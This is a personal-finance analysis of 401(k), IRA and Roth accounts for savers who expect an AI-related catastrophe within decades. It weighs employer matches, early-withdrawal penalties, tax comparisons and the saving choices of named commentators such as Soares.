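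In 2026, workers can put up to $24,500 into a 401(k) and $7,500 into an IRA, according to *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026* (2025) from the IRS, the US tax agency. Percival (2026) reports in *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027* that the 401(k) limit rises to $25,500 in 2027, while the IRA limit stays the same. Employer contributions don't count toward the worker's limit. Single people with incomes of $168,000 or more can't contribute directly to a Roth IRA in 2026.

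Savers who withdraw money before age 59½ usually owe 10% on top of income tax. The IRS lists about two dozen exceptions.

| Reason for the withdrawal | 401(k) | IRA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the employer in or after the year one turns 55 | Yes | No | None |
| A series of roughly equal payments | Yes | Yes | Set by a formula |
| Death, or total and permanent disability | Yes | Yes | None |
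| Birth or adoption | Yes | Yes | $5,000 per child |
| Personal or family emergency | Yes | Yes | $1,000, once a year |
| First home | No | Yes | $10,000 |
| Higher education | No | Yes | Qualified expenses |

These exceptions remove the penalty but not the income tax. Few of them would help a healthy 40-year-old who wanted to spend everything before an expected disaster.

Roth contributions are much easier to withdraw early. The IRS's *Additional tax on early distributions from traditional and Roth IRAs* explains that the penalty applies only to the part of a withdrawal that counts as income. Withdrawals from a Roth IRA come out of the saver's contributions first, and these don't count as income because the saver has already paid tax on them. Someone who has put in $35,000 over five years can therefore take out that amount at any time and owe nothing. An early withdrawal from a Roth 401(k)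 includes some of the gains, but workers who leave their employer can move the money to a Roth IRA before withdrawing it.

### What an employer match is worth

An employer match is the best reason to use a 401(k), because ordinary accounts offer nothing like it. The table shows what happens to $1,000 of salary if it grows 5% a year after inflation for twenty years. The last two columns multiply the result by the chance of surviving those twenty years, assuming a 50% chance of surviving the first ten. The twenty-year chance is 50% if all the risk falls in the first decade and 25% if the risk stays constant.

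| Employer match | Value after 20 years | With a 50% chance of survival | With a 25% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,650 | $1,330 | $660 |
| 50% | $3,980 | $1,990 | $995 |
| 100% | $5,310 | $2,650 | $1,330 |

These figures are before income tax, which makes no difference to the comparison if the saver pays the same rate now and in retirement.

At a 25% chance of survival, saving $1,000 without a match has an expected return of $660, which is a poor trade for $1,000 now unless the saver would otherwise be much poorer in old age. With a 50% match the trade is almost even, and with a 100% match it is a good one. A person with Soares's forecast could therefore sensibly contribute just enough to get the full match and save nothing more.

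A match can also pay off quickly. Someone who pays 24% income tax and takes $1,000 of salary in cash keeps $760. If they put the $1,000 into a traditional 401(k) with a 50% match, then leave the job and empty the account, they owe 34% of $1,500 in tax and penalty and keep $990. At these rates, any match above about 15% beats taking the cash.

This works only if the matched money already belongs to the worker. Some employers require a period of service first, and Percival advises people to check this before changing jobs. The requirement matters more to someone who doubts the world will last long enough for them to meet it.

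Some workers without an employer match will soon get one from the government. The federal Saver's Match will pay eligible people on low and moderate incomes up to 50% of the first $2,000 they save in a year. The first payments, for contributions for 2027, are due in 2028.

### Is the money really locked up?

People with short timelines often avoid retirement accounts because they want access to their money. Kaufman encouraged them to use the accounts anyway, at least in the US. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, he compared a Roth 401(k) with an ordinary investment account and pointed out that savers can get their contributions back by moving them to a Roth IRA.

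He also argued that the law protects retirement money better than ordinary savings. He said people who go bankrupt can keep roughly the first $1.5 million in their retirement accounts, and people who lose a lawsuit can keep a 401(k), though not an IRA. Most means tests also exclude retirement accounts, so someone who needs public help may not have to spend that money first. These protections are most useful in futures that go moderately badly, such as one with a long period of unemployment, and preparing for those futures is one of the main reasons for someone with a short timeline to save at all.

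Inflation is another point in favor of retirement accounts. If share prices and the cost of living both double, an investor is no richer but still owes tax on the apparent gain when selling the shares from an ordinary account.

One commenter objected strongly to Kaufman's use of a Roth account as his example. Kaufman had written that, after five years, savers could withdraw their gains tax-free through a series of equal payments. The commenter replied that savers under 59½ would still owe income tax on the gains, at rates that can be much higher than capital gains rates. The payments are also spread over the saver's life expectancy. If that is forty years and the world ends in ten, the saver will have received less than half of the money.

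The commenter is right about the rules. The mistake matters because people with short timelines may expect their investments to grow very fast. Most of the money in their accounts would then be gains, and only the contributions are easy to withdraw. At the top federal rates, someone who withdraws gains early from a Roth account loses 47% of them, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary account.

The commenter preferred traditional accounts. Their owners can move money into a Roth IRA, pay income tax on it that year, and withdraw the converted amount without a penalty five years later. This helps only people who can foresee their need for cash five years in advance.

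Kaufman replied with an example in which $100,000 of salary, less any tax due along the way, grows 2.6-fold and the saver then needs $152,000 in cash. He calculated that this would leave $46,000 invested with a traditional account converted five years earlier, $19,000 with an ordinary account, and $7,000 with a Roth. He concluded that the Roth was only slightly worse than the ordinary account, in a case chosen to favor his critic. But he charged capital gains tax on the whole sale instead of just the profit. Correcting this leaves about $30,000 in the ordinary account, so the Roth's disadvantage is roughly twice as large as he thought.

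His broader point still holds, because he was comparing the accounts across many possible futures, and the Roth does well in those where the saver reaches 59½. The commenter also kept some money in Roth accounts in case AI progress collapsed, but thought it a mistake for the percentage of one's savings held there to be much higher than one's percentage chance of living to use it.

### Do the tax advantages outweigh the penalty?

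Mowshowitz thinks people can withdraw money from a retirement account fairly cheaply in an emergency. He says it means paying a 10% penalty plus income tax, and waiting about a week. He also claims that it "does not even take that many years" before the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty.

That can be tested with $1,000 of salary, investments that grow 7% a year before inflation, a 24% income tax and a 15% tax on capital gains. A saver who empties a traditional 401(k) early, after n years, keeps

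$1,000 × 0.66 × 1.07^n

because income tax and the penalty together take 34%. A saver who uses an ordinary account pays income tax first, invests the remaining $760, and pays capital gains tax only when selling. That saver keeps

$760 × (0.85 × 1.07^n + 0.15)

| What the saver does | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empties a traditional 401(k) early | $660 | $1,298 | $2,554 | $5,376 |
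| Empties a Roth account early | $760 | $1,245 | $2,199 | $4,344 |
| Sells from an ordinary account | $760 | $1,385 | $2,614 | $5,376 |
| Empties a traditional 401(k) early, taxed at 12% | $780 | $1,534 | $3,018 | $6,353 |
| Withdraws from either retirement account after 59½ | $760 | $1,495 | $2,941 | $6,190 |

The traditional 401(k) takes about 31 years to catch up with the ordinary account. By then, anyone who started after the age of 28½ has reached 59½ and owes no penalty anyway. The penalty is about 13% of what would be left after income tax, while the ordinary account loses 15% of only the gains, so the tax on gains doesn't match the penalty until the investment has grown about eightfold. Someone who withdraws everything from a Roth account early never catches up.

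On these assumptions, Mowshowitz is wrong about how soon the tax advantages outweigh the penalty, but he is right that the penalty is modest. An early withdrawal from the traditional account leaves the saver with 6% less than an ordinary account would after ten years, and 2% less after twenty.

His claim does hold for someone whose income has fallen. If a worker contributes while paying a 24% tax rate and withdraws while paying 12%, the traditional account is worth more than an ordinary account from the start. This remains true even if the worker's income is low enough that they would owe no capital gains tax on the ordinary account. Someone who loses a job to AI and lives on the savings could easily be in this position. But the 12% rate covers only about $50,000 of taxable income a year for a single person, so they would have to spread the withdrawals over several years.

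The wait is shorter under other assumptions. If 2 percentage points of the 7% growth came as dividends, taxed at 15% each year, the traditional account would catch up in about 20 years. For someone who pays the top federal rates of 37% on income and 23.8% on capital gains, and receives no dividends, it would take about 16 years. The calculation leaves out state taxes, fees and changes in the law. It also assumes that the plan allows the withdrawal, though many plans restrict withdrawals by current employees.

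In the table, a saver who empties the traditional account after ten years ends up $87 worse off than with the ordinary account, while one who leaves it untouched until retirement in year twenty ends up $327 better off. That gain comes ten years later, so discounted at 7% a year, it is worth about $166 in year ten. The traditional account is therefore the better choice unless the saver is almost twice as likely to empty it in year ten as to reach retirement with it untouched. For example, if the chance of reaching retirement with the account untouched is 25%, the ordinary account is better only if the chance of emptying the traditional account in year ten is above about 48%.

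### A decade without contributions

The penalty is small compared with the cost of not having saved during the past decade. The table is based on a hypothetical worker who put the maximum into a 401(k) at the end of each year from 2016 to 2025, all of it in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It gives each contribution's approximate value in late November 2026, with dividends reinvested. The index then stood at about 7,317, according to market data published with Beren's *The 401(k) Limit Rises to $25,500 in 2027* (2026).

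| Year | Maximum contribution | Value in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $18,000 | $69,000 |
| 2017 | $18,000 | $57,000 |
| 2018 | $18,500 | $61,000 |
| 2019 | $19,000 | $48,000 |
| 2020 | $19,500 | $41,000 |
| 2021 | $19,500 | $32,000 |
| 2022 | $20,500 | $41,000 |
| 2023 | $22,500 | $36,000 |
| 2024 | $23,000 | $29,000 |
| 2025 | $23,500 | $25,000 |

The worker would have contributed $202,000 and would now have about $440,000. Shares did unusually well over that decade, helped in its later years by enthusiasm about AI. At 7% a year, the same contributions would have grown to about $290,000.

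Most of that $440,000 comes from saving rather than from using a 401(k). After income tax at 24%, it would provide about $334,000 in retirement. If the worker had paid income tax on the same salary and put the rest into an ordinary account, they would have about $307,000 after capital gains tax, or slightly less after tax on dividends. Skipping the 401(k) would therefore have cost about $27,000, less than a tenth of the cost of not saving at all. Even a worker who emptied the 401(k) today would keep about $290,000 after income tax and the penalty.

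The worker who didn't save had the money to spend. Contributions of $202,000 would have been about $154,000 in take-home pay, and the benefit of whatever that bought should be counted against the loss.

Few people save the maximum. A worker who contributed $6,000 a year and received a $3,000 match would have about $203,000 from the same fund, including about $68,000 from the match. Tiarsmith, who criticized Soares's choice as expensive to copy, estimates that someone earning $80,000 could lose roughly $50,000 in matching money and its growth over a decade. That estimate is reasonable, since an employer that matched half of contributions up to 6% of salary would add $2,400 a year, which would have grown to about $54,000 at the market's actual returns.

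### What Soares could have contributed

The $440,000 is not an estimate of what Soares gave up. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, based on the nonprofit's tax filings, lists his pay as $70,000 in both 2016 and 2017. An $18,000 contribution would have taken more than a quarter of his pre-tax pay. A low salary could therefore help explain why he stopped saving. It is a weak explanation for why he hasn't started again, since his pay had risen to $236,614 by 2024.

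He may also have had no 401(k) to pay into at first. MIRI now has a plan, but Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a summary of the plan's filings, lists none before 2021. The plan received $137,234 that year and held $141,554 at the end of it, which suggests that the plan was new. Until then, a MIRI employee could have used an IRA, which had an annual contribution limit of $5,500 in 2016. Someone who contributed the maximum each year from 2016 to 2025 would have put in $61,000 and would have about $133,000 today.

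It is less clear whether MIRI pays a match. Its 401(k) plan had 22 participants in 2024 and received $144,684, but Siviq doesn't separate MIRI's contributions from its employees'. MIRI's job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher* lists health insurance and flexible vacation but no match. This is weak evidence that there isn't one, since the advertisement doesn't mention the 401(k) plan either.

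Whether MIRI matches retirement contributions could make a large difference to its staff. METR, another nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, matches all contributions up to 8% of salary. An employee there who earns $150,000 and contributes nothing gives up $12,000 a year.

### When the answer changes

People close to retirement have less reason to avoid these accounts. At a constant 6.7% annual risk of extinction, someone who will retire in five years has about a 71% chance that humanity lasts that long, compared with 25% over twenty years. The early-withdrawal penalty is also a minor concern, because they will soon be 59½, or can leave their job at 55 or later and draw on that employer's 401(k) without it. Most workers aged 50 or older can also contribute more, up to $34,000 to a 401(k) in 2027, and Percival gives a limit of $37,250 for those who turn 60 to 63 that year.

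For people with children or other dependants, a mistaken forecast does more harm because others would share the consequences. If they die early from ordinary causes, their family inherits the retirement account and owes no penalty, so that risk is no reason to avoid one. But parents are more likely to need cash at short notice, and the penalty exceptions for emergencies and births cover only small amounts. It usually makes sense to build an emergency fund first, though it can be worth contributing enough to collect a generous employer match at the same time.

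Outside the US, retirement savings can be much harder to withdraw early. In the UK, people normally can't draw on a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028, unless they are seriously ill, and the tax on an unauthorized withdrawal can reach 55%. Mowshowitz's advice that people can empty an account for a 10% penalty doesn't apply there. A British worker who opts out of a workplace pension gives up the employer's contribution, which is normally at least 3% of the earnings that count toward the pension. Someone who is 35 and expects a disaster within fifteen years has to weigh that contribution against the near certainty that they couldn't spend it before then. Australian workers have less choice, because employers must pay 12% of most employees' ordinary earnings into a retirement fund.
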